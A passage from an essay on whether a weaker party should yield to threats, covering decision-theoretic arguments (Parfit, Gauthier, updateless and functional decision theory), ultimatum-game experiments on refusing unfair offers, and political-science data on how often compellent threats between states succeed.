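Parfit also grants that people might do better if they believed Gauthier's theory, but he points out that a useful belief can be false. He then borrows an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan to Gauthier's original argument, which was that, by the standard of the ordinary self-interest theory, people should give up that theory and adopt his. If the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two contradict each other. If the ordinary theory is false, it gives people no reason to adopt Gauthier's.

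This seems right as a point about truth, but it doesn't help a weaker party whose opponent can follow its reasoning. If that party agrees with Parfit and has no drug to take, the opponent will foresee its surrender and demand everything.

### Theories that choose policies

Some decision theorists have tried to remove the conflict by redefining what an agent chooses. *Updateless decision theory*, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to follow the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. *Functional decision theory*, which the artificial intelligence researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, treats a decision as the result of a procedure that other people may also have worked through. Two working calculators given the same sum must show the same answer. Similarly, someone who accurately predicts a decision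 has in effect already run the procedure that will produce it.

Both theories tell an agent to refuse a threat that its opponent makes only because it expects the agent to yield. In the running example, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Before making a demand, the stronger party works out how the weaker party would answer.
2. If it does this well, its forecast and the weaker party's actual answer come from the same reasoning, so they match.
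3. The weaker party therefore can't treat the forecast as fixed while it considers different answers. If its reasoning leads to "yield", the stronger party will have forecast "yield".
4. A forecast of "yield" leads to a demand for 100, which leaves the weaker party 0. A forecast of "refuse anything below 5" leads to a demand for 95, which leaves it 5.
5. The weaker party's reasoning should therefore lead it to refuse.

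If the forecasts were perfect, an agent that reasoned this way would never face the full demand. Suppose instead that the stronger party predicts the policy correctly nine times in ten. The policy is then worth 2.5 on average (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20). In the tenth case, the stronger party makes the full demand and the agent still refuses, because refusing is part of the policy that was worth 2.5.

Kavka, Gauthier and Parfit were arguing about this tenth case, and the new theories don't entirely avoid the problem it raises. The agent loses 20 for certain, and the gains that justify the loss come in cases that didn't happen. It also can't say that its answer determined the forecast, since it knows this forecast was wrong. It has to choose as if it hadn't yet seen the demand. A defender will say that an agent who makes an exception whenever the demand arrives is an agent who yields, and that a good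 forecaster would have noticed. Parfit could agree and reply that this shows only why the policy is useful.

The theories handle his robber better than Gauthier did. They evaluate whole policies, and a policy of refusing to open the safe is better without the burned manuscripts. But under them, the islander should probably keep his coconut and die, as long as such lapses were rare enough when he chose his policy. He could adopt a policy with exceptions, such as giving in if a rescue party has just landed. But the bomber could then wait for a rescue party before making his threat.

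### Doing at least as well as a rock

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes and then disputes a simpler argument by Yudkowsky for refusing threats. Yudkowsky claims that a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock, because doing what a rock does is easy and takes few resources. He makes an exception for an opponent who specifically wants to punish certain ways of deciding and will accept a loss to do it.

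His example adds a third option to the prisoner's dilemma. Besides cooperating or defecting (cheating), either player can press Nuke, which gives both of them −100. For the other outcomes, suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The players may be programs that can read each other's code, or politicians with a record of keeping their word.

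An earlier LessWrong post, *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a blackmailer who defects if his opponent cooperates and presses Nuke if she does anything else. If she responds to the threat, she cooperates and gets 0 while he gets 3. But nobody would have a reason to threaten a rock that always defects, because a threat can't make it cooperate. Its opponent would defect too and the rock would get 1, so in this game an agent that responds to threats does worse than a rock.

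Yudkowsky concludes that agents should be able to respond to offers that benefit both sides but not to threats. An agent that, like a rock, could respond to neither would miss the chance to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and would get a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

The 2025 post objects that a blackmailer may have a good reason to nuke rocks. If he spared them, his other victims would learn that they could protect themselves by becoming rocks. So he nukes one now and then to keep the rest convinced that surrender is their best option. He has made himself into a rock too, one that always plays the aggressive move. The post asks whether an agent with Yudkowsky's kind of theory would really refuse him and let both of them be destroyed.

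This blackmailer seems to fall under Yudkowsky's exception, since he accepts a loss to punish people for how they make decisions. But that makes the exception much broader than it first sounds, because Leeson's pirates did the same thing when they slaughtered crews that resisted, and they weren't acting out of spite.

The blackmailer gains only if he can still frighten enough victims. With the payoffs above, nuking a rock leaves him 101 worse off, because he gets −100 instead of the 1 from mutual defection. Each victim who then surrenders gives him 3, which is 2 more than mutual defection would. He therefore needs at least 51 victims who would have become rocks if he hadn't made an example of one. If most of his potential victims would refuse whatever he did, he can't recover the loss. Yudkowsky's advice is much safer for an agent surrounded by others who follow it than for the first to try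 it. The stronger party loses far less by fighting in the running example, where it ends up only 5 worse off than if it had settled for 95.

### Refusing at random

A weaker party that always refuses unfair terms loses a lot whenever the stronger party misjudges this policy. Yudkowsky has proposed a policy with smaller losses, which is to accept unfair terms sometimes, but not often enough for the stronger party to gain by offering them.

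In the running example, suppose that the fair settlement leaves the weaker party 5 and the stronger party 95. If the stronger party leaves only s, which is less than 5, it gets 100 − s when the weaker party accepts and 90 when they fight. Let a be the chance that the weaker party accepts. The stronger party's average payoff is

a(100 − s) + 90(1 − a) = 90 + a(10 − s)

The stronger party's expected payoff is less than 95 as long as the weaker party accepts an offer of s with a probability a that is less than 5/(10 − s). If the stronger party offers nothing, the weaker party should accept with a probability just under one half. The stronger party then expects slightly less than the 95 it would have received by making the fair offer.

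| Left to the weaker party | Accept with a probability just under | Weaker party's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | −10 |
| 1 | 56 percent | −8.3 |
| 2 | 62.5 percent | −6.3 |
| 3 | 71 percent | −3.6 |
| 4 | 83 percent | 0 |

A party that always refused would get −20 in every row. Randomising therefore halves the loss from an unexpected demand for everything, while still giving the stronger party a reason to offer 5. A policy of always refusing less than 5 is worthwhile only if the chance that the stronger party notices it is more than 80 percent, but the random version needs a chance of only about 67 percent.

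The random rule also leads to war less often than strict refusal when the two parties honestly disagree about what is fair. If the stronger party thinks that leaving the weaker party 3 is fair and the weaker party insists on 5, strict refusal makes war certain. Under the random rule, they fight a little more than a quarter of the time. That is still a high risk of war for a disagreement over 2 percent of the prize.

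The weaker party has to know roughly how much its opponent dislikes fighting. If the weaker party accepts total demands half the time, but a fight would reduce the stronger party's payoff by only 6, the stronger party would average 97 by demanding everything, more than it gets from the fair offer. To remove that advantage, the weaker party would have to accept less than one time in six. A party that knows little about its opponent's payoffs can't calculate a safe probability and has to accept less often, or never.

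Randomising also doesn't answer Kavka's question. If the coin comes up "fight", the weaker party still gets 0 by surrendering and −20 by resisting. A party that would ignore the coin at this point isn't following the rule, and an opponent who can predict that will demand everything. Randomising reduces how often the weaker party has to make itself worse off by resisting, but the party must still be willing to do it.

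### Opponents the policy can't influence

All these arguments for refusing hold only if the stronger party's behaviour depends on what it expects the weaker party to do. A policy-based theory gives a driver no reason to hold his course when a boulder rolls into the road, because the boulder would have come down whatever kind of driver he was. It also gives a homeowner no reason to ignore a lender who will repossess the house if he stops paying. The lender repossesses to recover its money, and would do so even if the threat had never frightened any borrower into paying.

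Most conquerors resemble the lender more than the blackmailer. In the running example, the stronger party gets 90 by fighting and nothing by leaving the weaker party alone, so it would attack even a party that was certain to refuse. A policy of refusal can therefore affect only the remaining 10, which the stronger party would lose in a fight. Suppose instead that the stronger party would lose 110 by fighting for the prize of 100, leaving it with −10. It would then have no reason to attack a party it expected to resist, and a policy of refusal could protect everything the weaker party had. The theories are therefore most useful against a party that can destroy its victim but can't profit from doing so, which may be true of a government making a nuclear ultimatum.

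The stronger party must also be able to tell what the weaker party's policy is. Parfit reports that Gauthier assumed people are *translucent*, meaning that others can often but not always see their real intentions. Two programs that can read each other's code are almost fully transparent to each other, but a city and a foreign army are not. If the stronger party chooses its demand without considering how this particular opponent will respond, the same policy-based theories imply that the weaker party should surrender, because refusing gains it nothing.

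A stronger party can take advantage of this by pretending to be a boulder. It might send envoys who have no power to negotiate, like the Athenian generals in Dal Borgo's account of Melos, or make a show of ignoring its victims' replies. Under the theory, the weaker party should treat a manufactured boulder as a threat and refuse it. If the stronger party became unresponsive *because* it expected others to give way, then giving way made the trick worthwhile. This reasoning is sound, but the weaker party must tell a real boulder from a manufactured one, and it loses 20 if it makes a mistake.

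It is also unclear why the weaker party, rather than the stronger, should get to be inflexible. Each side wants the other to adapt, and choosing a policy in advance doesn't settle which of them will. Some considerations may favour the target, such as the common interest that many potential victims have in refusing. But a stronger party with many victims has just as much reason never to back down. Decision theorists haven't worked out in general what two agents that choose their policies in advance would do when they meet.

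### What counts as a threat, and what counts as fair

The weaker party needs a baseline before it can call terms unfair, and decision theory doesn't supply one. The figure of 5 is the middle of the range of settlements that both sides in the running example prefer to fighting. Another possible standard is that a fair settlement gives both sides an equal gain over fighting. A fight leaves them with a total of 70 and a settlement with 100, so each should gain 15, which would leave the weaker party with −5. By this standard, even a surrender of the whole prize would be unfair to the stronger party, because it would leave the weaker party 20 better off than fighting and the stronger party only 10. If the baseline is instead being left in peace, any demand is unfair.

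For the same reason, one party may describe as a threat what the other sees as an ordinary offer or the enforcement of an old claim. MacIntosh, in *We Have Met the Grey Zone and He is Us*, finds this ambiguity in "grey zone" conflict, which consists of hostile acts between states that stop short of open war. He suggests that some apparent attacks may be a form of bargaining between countries that haven't yet agreed on any rules. A state that refuses everything it regards as a threat could end up fighting over acts that may have been meant as bargaining.

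MacIntosh also discusses demands that are each too small to be worth a fight, like the steps in Schelling's salami tactics. A party with a policy of refusal has to draw a line somewhere, and often no place is better than another. MacIntosh argues that drawing a sharp line can still be rational, but warns that if both sides do this, they may escalate into a conflict that neither wants.

### Why individuals in a threatened group would fight

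Even if it is rational for a country to resist, each person who has to fight may prefer to stay at home. Yudkowsky discusses this in a story about a country of rational people attacked by barbarians who know nothing about decision theory. The barbarians believe that heaven rewards courage, so they fight without hesitation. It seems that each rational citizen would rather someone else fought, so the country would lose.

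Yudkowsky replies that this gets rationality wrong. He doesn't think every voter wasted his time in an election won by 100,000 votes to 99,998, even though no single vote changed the result. When many people reason the same way, each should consider what happens if that reasoning leads them all to stay at home. They would in effect have chosen to let the barbarians win.

He suggests choosing soldiers by lottery. Suppose a country has 1,000 citizens, and each would lose 30 if it surrendered. An army of 200 could drive the invaders off, but each soldier would have an even chance of dying. If death counts as a loss of 100, each soldier's expected loss is 50. Before the draw, each citizen has a one in five chance of being chosen, so their expected loss is only 10. Everyone therefore prefers the lottery to surrender.

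A citizen chosen by the lottery expects to lose 50 by fighting. If he alone deserts, the army will almost certainly win without him, and he loses nothing. Even if every soldier reasons this way and deserts, he loses only 30, so asking "what if everyone did that?" is not enough to make him fight. To fight, he has to keep judging the lottery as he did before he knew the result, just as the weaker party has to judge its policy as if the demand hadn't arrived. Yudkowsky thinks agents with the right decision theory would do this and march even to their deaths.

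Yudkowsky doesn't expect quite so much of human beings, but he thinks many would volunteer, because they care about one another and what they are defending. If too few did, the citizens could agree before the lottery to give the chosen soldiers drugs for courage and to shoot any who ran away. Each would accept this, knowing he might be the one shot, because it gave him the best chance of survival. Yudkowsky distinguishes such an agreement from most real conscription, which he regards as a tool of rulers, and he defends the Americans who fled to Canada to avoid fighting in Vietnam.

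The same reasoning could apply to a group of cities facing one conqueror. A city that resists may be destroyed for the benefit of its neighbours, but the cities might all prefer a policy of resistance before they know which of them will be attacked first.

The argument depends on people reasoning alike, but real citizens differ in courage, what they value and how much they would lose under foreign rule. Some may prefer surrender even before the lottery, and shooting them for desertion enforces an agreement they never made. The argument also assumes that the group would rather fight than surrender. That preference makes sense when an army of 200 can save the country. But if the army is certain to lose and its resistance deters nobody, the lottery only decides who must fight, and the citizens need some other reason to resist.

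## What refusals in experiments show about utility-based arguments

Someone who fights on in a hopeless war may care about something the payoffs leave out, or may be too angry to compare them, rather than be following a policy. We can rarely tell which from history, because nobody knows exactly what the parties wanted or expected. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the payoffs in cash and pay them immediately. A responder who plays one ultimatum game with an unknown stranger can't hope to win a fight, has little reason to distrust the terms, and can't build a reputation with the proposer. If she cared only about money, she would accept any positive offer, but many responders reject some positive offers.

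### Refusals over small sums

The economists Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. *Experimental and behavioral economics*, a set of lecture slides by Falk, reports their results for 21 pairs of players who divided sums of up to 10 German marks. First-time proposers offered 37 percent on average, and the most common offer was an equal split. When the players came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent and only two proposers offered half. Experience had moved the offers a little closer to what the theory predicts, but responders refused five of the 21.

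Later experiments gave similar results. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 percent on average, and responders refused 16 percent of offers. That rate understates how willing responders are to refuse low offers, because most of the offers were fairly generous. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, note that in many experiments about half of responders refuse offers below 30 percent. They also note that proposers give less in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. So proposers in the ultimatum game are generous partly because they risk being refused.

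Some experimenters use the *strategy method*, in which a responder states her answer to every possible offer before she learns which one she has received. Oosterbeek and colleagues found in the combined results that responders are less willing to accept offers under this method. This bears on the theories of policy because people who have to choose a whole policy seem to choose a tougher one, even though the proposer doesn't see it before making an offer.

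### Refusals over a year's income

One objection is that these refusals are cheap. Annoying a greedy stranger may be worth two dollars, but we can infer little from that about someone who would lose a fortune by refusing.

Cameron (1995), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, tested this in Indonesia, where she could afford stakes worth three times what an average participant spent in a month. Responders refused a given percentage offer about as often as they did at low stakes. But proposers also became slightly more generous as the stakes rose, which makes refusals harder to study, because responders can rarely refuse low offers if few proposers make them.

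Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, dealt with this by designing the game to encourage proposers to make low offers. They ran it in villages in northeast India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary of the experiment, the largest sum was about a year's income and the second largest about a month's. Responders refused more than a quarter of the offers when a month's income was at stake, but only one in 24 when a year's income was. Proposers also offered a smaller percentage as the stakes rose, so responders were accepting worse divisions.

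With only 24 responders, the true rate of refusal at the highest stakes could easily be one in ten. Still, we would expect this drop from people who care about fair treatment but will give up only so much for it. Suppose a responder would give up to 300 rupees rather than accept a fifth of the total. She refuses 4 rupees out of 20 and 40 out of 200, but she accepts 400 out of 2,000 and 4,000 out of 20,000. If her resentment grew in proportion to the sum, she would refuse at every level, which is closer to what Cameron found.

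The experiment in the Indian villages gives good reason to doubt that people who refuse when small sums are at stake would refuse however much they stood to lose. Wars also have high stakes, but the result may not apply to them, because the experiment raised the amount responders lost by refusing without changing what they had to accept, which was always a smaller share of somebody else's money. A conqueror who threatens a heavier loss may also be demanding a people's independence, which they may value as much as what they would lose by resisting.

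### When refusing hurts only the refuser

In the *impunity game*, the responder can still refuse her own share, but she can't punish the proposer by doing so, because he keeps his either way. A refusal makes her poorer and the division more unequal, so neither a wish to punish him nor a dislike of inequality gives her a reason to refuse. In a private version, the proposer never learns her answer.

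In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) found that 30 to 40 percent of responders refused unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the ultimatum game. About as many refused in the private version of the impunity game, giving up money even though the proposer would not learn of their refusal.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, suspected that being observed had influenced refusals in the earlier experiments, since the experimenters could see what each participant had chosen and people behave differently when watched. They therefore gave Chinese students envelopes that contained an offer and the cash. A student offered 2 yuan (about 30 US cents at the time) out of 10 went alone into a cubicle and either pocketed the money or left it in the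 envelope, then sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box with everyone else's. In other sessions, a silent experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched.

When the experimenter was watching but the proposer would never find out, 58 percent of the students refused the money. When nobody could find out, 31 percent still refused it. An audience therefore accounts for nearly half of the refusals in the first case.

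Buskens and colleagues got a very different result. Their participants played 48 short games, half ultimatum and half impunity, each with a new randomly drawn partner. Proposers could offer only an equal split or 20 percent, and they didn't know which game they were in, so unfair offers were equally common in both. Proposers learned only their total points at the end, so responders couldn't teach them to make fairer offers by refusing. Responders refused 33.3 percent of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 percent in the impunity game.

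| Version of the game | Yamagishi and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Buskens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum: refusal costs both players | 60–70% | Not tested | 33.3% |
| Impunity: the proposer learns of the refusal | 30–40% | 53–59% | Not tested |
| Impunity: the proposer doesn't learn of it | About the same | 58% | 6.5% |
| Impunity: nobody learns of it | Not tested | 31% | Not tested |

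Nobody has fully explained the difference between 6.5 percent and 31 percent. Buskens and colleagues object that some earlier experimenters used prearranged offers, which participants may have seen through. The Chinese study used such offers, and its proposers didn't exist. A student who guessed this might have treated the envelope as a test of character rather than a payment. On the other hand, someone who plays 24 impunity games in one session, in two runs of 12, may tire of refusing as a gesture. Yamagishi's group had attributed an earlier finding of few refusals to instructions that avoided the words "accept" and "reject", but Buskens and colleagues used those words and still found few refusals.

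In all three studies, some people refused even when refusing could not benefit them. In the two studies that compared the games, people refused more often when the proposer had something to lose. Concern with the proposer's payoff therefore explains many refusals but not all.

In a questionnaire in the Chinese study, the students said how they would answer each possible division, with no money at stake. Even in the fully private version, 26 percent said they would refuse 9 yuan out of 10, while only 8 percent would refuse an equal split. Feeling insulted can't explain refusing such a generous offer. Perhaps these students disliked being unfairly favoured, since refusing would reduce the gap between the players from 8 yuan to 1. Or perhaps they found it easy to act on principle when the money was hypothetical.

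### Anger as a commitment

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that feelings can act as binding commitments. In his example, Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. Taking Smith to court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings, so if Jones considers only his financial interest, he won't sue, and Smith can steal the briefcase safely. But if Smith knows that theft makes Jones furious enough to go to court whatever it costs, he leaves the briefcase alone. Jones therefore benefits from being willing to sue at a loss, as long as others can tell that he is.

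It has to show in a way that calm people can't easily copy. Frank thought that faces, voices and blushes give people some evidence of each other's feelings, though not perfect evidence. If anyone could fake a temper, Smith would learn to ignore tempers. (This is the same condition of being partly readable that Gauthier needed for his sincere promises.)

Critoph (2019), in *Essays on Conflict Economics*, describes a similar idea from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who thought that emotions may go against a person's own interest and still serve "evolutionary self-interest". Critoph's own model gives each party a degree of "peaceability", a measure of its psychological disposition towards conflict, and she finds that low peaceability can help a weak fighter.

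Yamagishi's group used this theory to explain the private refusals. A person whose anger went away whenever nobody was looking would not be reliably committed to anything. Anger that protects her in important encounters may therefore also cost her money in some unimportant ones.

Buskens and colleagues' measurements fit this account badly. They recorded the electrical activity of some responders' brains and faces, and asked all responders how they had felt. Responders reported *more* anger at unfair offers in the impunity game, where they almost always accepted. Unfair offers made some of them frown, but frowning didn't predict refusal. A brain signal that researchers associate with broken expectations did predict refusal among people who had scored as more concerned for others on a separate test.

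Buskens and colleagues conclude that people refuse because they want to restore fairness, not because they are angry. This seems right for their own experiment, but the highest average anger was only 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, between "a little" and "moderately". Frank was writing about rage, so an experiment in which people were repeatedly but only mildly irritated is a weak test of his theory.

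### Payments that harden refusal

Most people who refuse a bad offer will accept a better one, but Scott Atran and Jeremy Ginges study *sacred values*, which people refuse to trade for any material goods. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and two colleagues surveyed Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required their side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return.

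The researchers varied what came with the concession. Some respondents read about the basic deal, and others about the same deal with a large material benefit added, such as money for their people. In a third version, the other side gave up something sacred to it, which brought the respondents no material gain.

If money is good, adding it to a deal should make the deal more attractive, or at worst make no difference. But people who held the issue sacred reported more anger or more support for violence when the deal included money. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side softened their opposition.

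This is hard to fit into a model that adds up the value of each part of a deal. It makes more sense if the payment changes what the respondent thinks he is being asked to do. He may see giving up land for peace as a painful compromise, but giving it up for cash as selling it. A party that thinks this way can still negotiate, but offering it a bigger bribe is the wrong approach.

The deals were hypothetical, so respondents gave up no real money by refusing. They may also have been bargaining. Schelling observed that a negotiator who ties his position to a principle is harder to move, and respondents could tie theirs to one by telling a pollster that the homeland has no price. Bargaining would explain why they rejected the money, but it is less clear why it would lead them to say they were angrier.

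### Harm that strengthens resolve

A utility-based argument depends on the assumption that a party becomes less willing to fight as fighting becomes more harmful to it. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) investigated cases in which harm seems to make a party more willing to fight. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 showed Americans some of the harm that war would bring, but it made them much more willing to go to war.

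An example like this doesn't prove that the harm caused the resolve. The attack also revealed that Japan was more dangerous than many Americans had thought. Americans may already have been willing to fight if attacked, or they may have wanted the deaths not to be in vain, which is the sunk-cost fallacy.

Dafoe and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with survey experiments in which Americans read about a confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. In one version, the Chinese attacked and an American died. This raised the share of respondents willing to use force from 40 to 64 percent. It also led respondents to accept greater economic losses, more casualties and a higher risk of war.

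An attack still tells people something about the attacker, so the researchers added two stories in which planes flew dangerously close to each other. In one, the planes narrowly missed. In the other, they collided by chance and the American pilot died. Respondents drew the same conclusions about China's strength and intentions from both stories, but those who read about the death wanted a stronger response. In another version, a storm brought down an American plane on a routine patrol in the same area. Respondents who read about this death were no more determined than the control group, which counts against the explanation that people are generally reluctant to let past losses go to waste.

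Dafoe and colleagues think concern for honour and reputation explains the difference. Respondents who had read about the attack or the collision gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the pilot. The evidence for reputation was weaker, and respondents generally still cared most about avoiding a deadly conflict.

The survey by Cebul and colleagues, also about Americans facing China, found that greater Chinese power made people slightly less willing to resist. The two results are compatible because an opponent's ability to do harm is a reason to give in, but harm it has already done can make giving in feel humiliating. A stronger party that hurts its target a little to prove it is serious may therefore weaken the effect of its threat. Neither survey asked people what they would do if their own side was sure to lose.

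### Three readings of a refusal

Suppose the weaker party in the running example refuses a demand for everything, even though surrender would give it 0 and fighting would give it −20. There are three ways to interpret this refusal.

The first is that **the payoffs are wrong**. Suppose the weaker party also values not having submitted at 25. Fighting is then worth 5 to it, and refusing is its best choice. A prediction of surrender fails because it used the wrong numbers, and so does advice to surrender, since following it would give the party 0 instead of 5. The method still works with the right numbers, and now implies that the party will refuse to give up everything but will accept terms that leave it 6. The stronger party should be glad to offer those terms, since 94 is better than 90.

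The second is that **the party is following a policy**. It has no hidden values and really does lose 20 by fighting. It refuses because it adopted a rule of refusing such demands, and the rule was worth having. The prediction fails because it was based only on the act. Whether the advice fails depends on whether a rational agent should judge the policy or the act, which Gauthier and Parfit dispute.

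The third possibility is that **the party is not maximising anything**, because it is furious or confused, or has never compared the options. The prediction that it would surrender fails again, but the advice to surrender still holds, because surrender would have been better by the party's own standards, as it may later admit.

| Reading of the refusal | Does the prediction of surrender hold? | Does the advice to surrender hold? |
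|---|---|---|
| The payoffs are wrong | No | No |
| The party follows a policy | No | Only if acts, and not policies, are the right thing to judge |
| The party isn't maximising | No | Yes |

A refusal is therefore much better evidence against the prediction than against the advice. Someone who cites the ultimatum experiments to show that resistance is rational assumes one of the first two readings, while someone who calls the refusers irrational for giving up money assumes the third.

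The readings can also overlap. When Frank's Jones goes to court in anger, he isn't maximising, but his temper may already have deterred several thefts. Advice to calm down is therefore good only if we judge what he does today rather than his character over a lifetime.

### Could any act count as maximising?

One objection to the first reading is that the claim that people maximise utility seems compatible with anything they do. An economist can always invent a payoff that makes a party's choice the best one, such as survival if it surrenders or honour if it fights.

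A single refusal on its own does fit any of the readings. But once we infer a payoff from one choice, we can use it to predict others. Suppose a responder refuses 20 coins out of 100, and we explain this by her wish to stop the proposer from getting 80. She should then accept the same 20 in an impunity game, where refusing wouldn't stop him. If she refuses there too, that explanation was wrong or incomplete. We might say instead that she hates taking an insulting offer from a person, but then she should accept 20 coins from a computer. Each new explanation leads to a new prediction that further observations can refute.

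Utility theory also requires a person's choices to be consistent. Suppose someone prefers a fight to terms that leave her 5, those terms to terms that leave her 3, and the terms that leave her 3 to a fight. No fixed payoffs can describe these preferences, because each option would have to be worth more than itself. We could still defend the theory by saying that her values changed between the questions, but if we did that every time, no choices could count against the theory and it would be empty.

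The objection damages the surrender argument more than it damages utility theory. The argument needs payoffs that we can state before the weaker party chooses, such as lives, territory and money. A defender who explains a refusal by saying that the weaker party must have valued honour more than survival keeps the claim that people maximise utility, but gives up the claim that this party should have surrendered.

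### Evidence that separates the readings

If people refuse offers to get something they value, such as fairness or the proposer's disappointment, they should refuse less often when refusing costs them more money. The Indian experiment, with stakes as high as a year's income, fits this prediction and counts against the idea that blind anger takes over. It doesn't rule out the possibility that refusers follow a policy, because a sensible policy against unfair offers could include an exception for an offer that will never come again.

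Refusals that depend on being observed suggest that people are protecting a reputation, and so following a policy of refusing. *Collective Labor Supply in Decentralized Spot Markets* used a field experiment in 183 villages to test whether farm workers would take jobs below the usual daily wage. Employers visited 502 workers at home and offered them a job at either the usual wage or 10 percent less. The experiment also varied how widely others would learn of the wage. Workers were willing to take the lower wage, but much less so if their neighbours would hear about it. Workers would also pay to punish people who had accepted a cut. A worker who openly accepted the lower wage would therefore have lost more than he gained, which explains the refusals better than stubbornness does.

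The effect of the silent experimenter in the Chinese study's cubicle is harder to interpret. She was never going to make the students an offer, so refusing in front of her couldn't win better terms later. The students may have cared what she thought of them, in which case the calculation left out a payoff. They may also have been acting from habit, following a policy of refusal without checking whether it still made sense. *Perceived relative social status and cognitive load influence acceptance of unfair offers* describes the hypothesis that people learn in ordinary life that accepting bad treatment invites more of it, and bring this lesson into anonymous games where it doesn't apply.

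Side payments provide a third test. If the missing payoff is an ordinary one, enough money will outweigh it. If money makes the refusal firmer and an apology makes it weaker, the party probably holds a sacred value. Sometimes a side payment that costs almost nothing is enough. Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion expression in human punishment behavior*, found that responders can be more inclined to refuse when the experiment restricts how they can express their feelings. This suggests that some people refuse partly to tell the proposer what they think of him, and that a chance to complain can take the place of refusing.

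Refusals also depend on who makes the offer. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* reports that responders refuse low offers much less often when they think they are playing against a computer. This counts against simple confusion, since someone who had misunderstood the rules would also misunderstand them when playing a computer. It doesn't distinguish between the first two readings, because a computer doesn't insult anyone or learn from a refusal.

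Overall, the laboratory evidence favours the first reading for most refusals, with some role for reputation and a minority that nobody can explain well. It comes mostly from individuals dividing small sums, so it is better evidence of what kinds of motive exist than of how strong they would be in a besieged city.

### Why doubt alone changes the demand

A stronger party deciding what to demand needs to know how likely each demand is to be refused. Which reading is correct doesn't matter for that decision, because a refusal leads to the same fight whatever caused it.

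Proposers in experiments already face this problem. Someone who tries to keep 80 out of 100 gets nothing if the responder refuses. If more than 37.5 percent of responders refuse, he averages less than the 50 he would get from an equal split that everyone accepted. With the refusal rate that Buskens and colleagues found, he averages about 53, barely more than the equal split. With the rates in Yamagishi's ultimatum games, he averages between 24 and 32.

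In the running example, a stronger party that is sure its opponent will maximise the stated payoffs demands everything and gets 100. If it has doubts, it estimates the chance that its opponent will refuse and they will fight, in which case it gets 90.

| Left to the weaker party | Chance of refusal | Stronger party's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 percent | 97.0 |
| 1 | 20 percent | 97.2 |
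| 2 | 5 percent | 97.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 95.0 |

The best demand in the table leaves the weaker party 2. Even if the weaker party is perfectly rational and ready to surrender everything, it keeps the 2 because its opponent can't be sure of that. If fighting were worse for the stronger party and left it with −10, demanding everything would be worth only 67 on average, and its best choice in the table would be to leave 5.

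Doubt has this effect only if milder terms are more likely to be accepted. If the opponent is 30 percent likely to refuse any offer, however mild, the stronger party has no reason to concede anything. The stronger party also has to allow for pretence, since Critoph shows that a party can gain by misrepresenting how willing it is to fight. Depending on the sides' strengths and shares, though, it may do better to seem less willing to fight than it is.

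The form of the demand may matter as much as its size. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that the risk of provocation could explain why governments often make coercive demands privately at first, since a target can yield in private with less damage to its honour. If the stronger party wants something the weaker party holds sacred, adding money to the offer could raise the chance of refusal.

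## What happened when weaker states refused

A government that refuses a stronger state risks its people's lives and its country's independence, which is far more than someone risks by turning down 20 coins in a laboratory. The motives that matter in an ultimatum game could therefore have little effect on its decision. Political scientists have studied real threats to find out how often weaker states give in, and why some don't.

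### How often threats work

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 cases in which one state threatened to use force unless another changed something. The demand had to be explicit and call for a material change, such as leaving territory, paying reparations or admitting weapons inspectors. Sechser left out threats between states already at war, threats against rebels, and warnings not to retake what a state had already seized. He kept threats that may have been insincere, because targets often can't tell at the time.

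The targets complied in full in 87 cases, or 41.4 percent. Sechser counts a threat as successful only if the target met the main substance of the demand, so the other 59 percent were not all flat refusals. He compares his figure with two studies of deterrent threats, which found success rates of 59 and 50 percent. His lower figure fits Schelling's view that it is harder to make an opponent act than to make him stay where he is, though Sechser calls the comparison tentative.

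If weaker parties simply compared the payoffs of fighting and yielding, we might expect threats from stronger states to work more often. In Sechser's data they worked less often:

| The challenger | Number of threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had a nuclear advantage over the target | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
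| Mobilised troops or made another show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

The nuclear figures are based on only six successes. Only one of them, a Soviet threat against France during the 1956 Suez crisis, plausibly included a hint that the challenger might use nuclear weapons. The table therefore provides very little evidence about how governments respond to a nuclear ultimatum.

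In the last two rows, half of the threats that came with a show of force succeeded, compared with one in eight of those that came without. That is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that states won't be bullied. Targets seem to pay close attention to whether the challenger intends to carry out the threat.

### Why stronger challengers may fail more often

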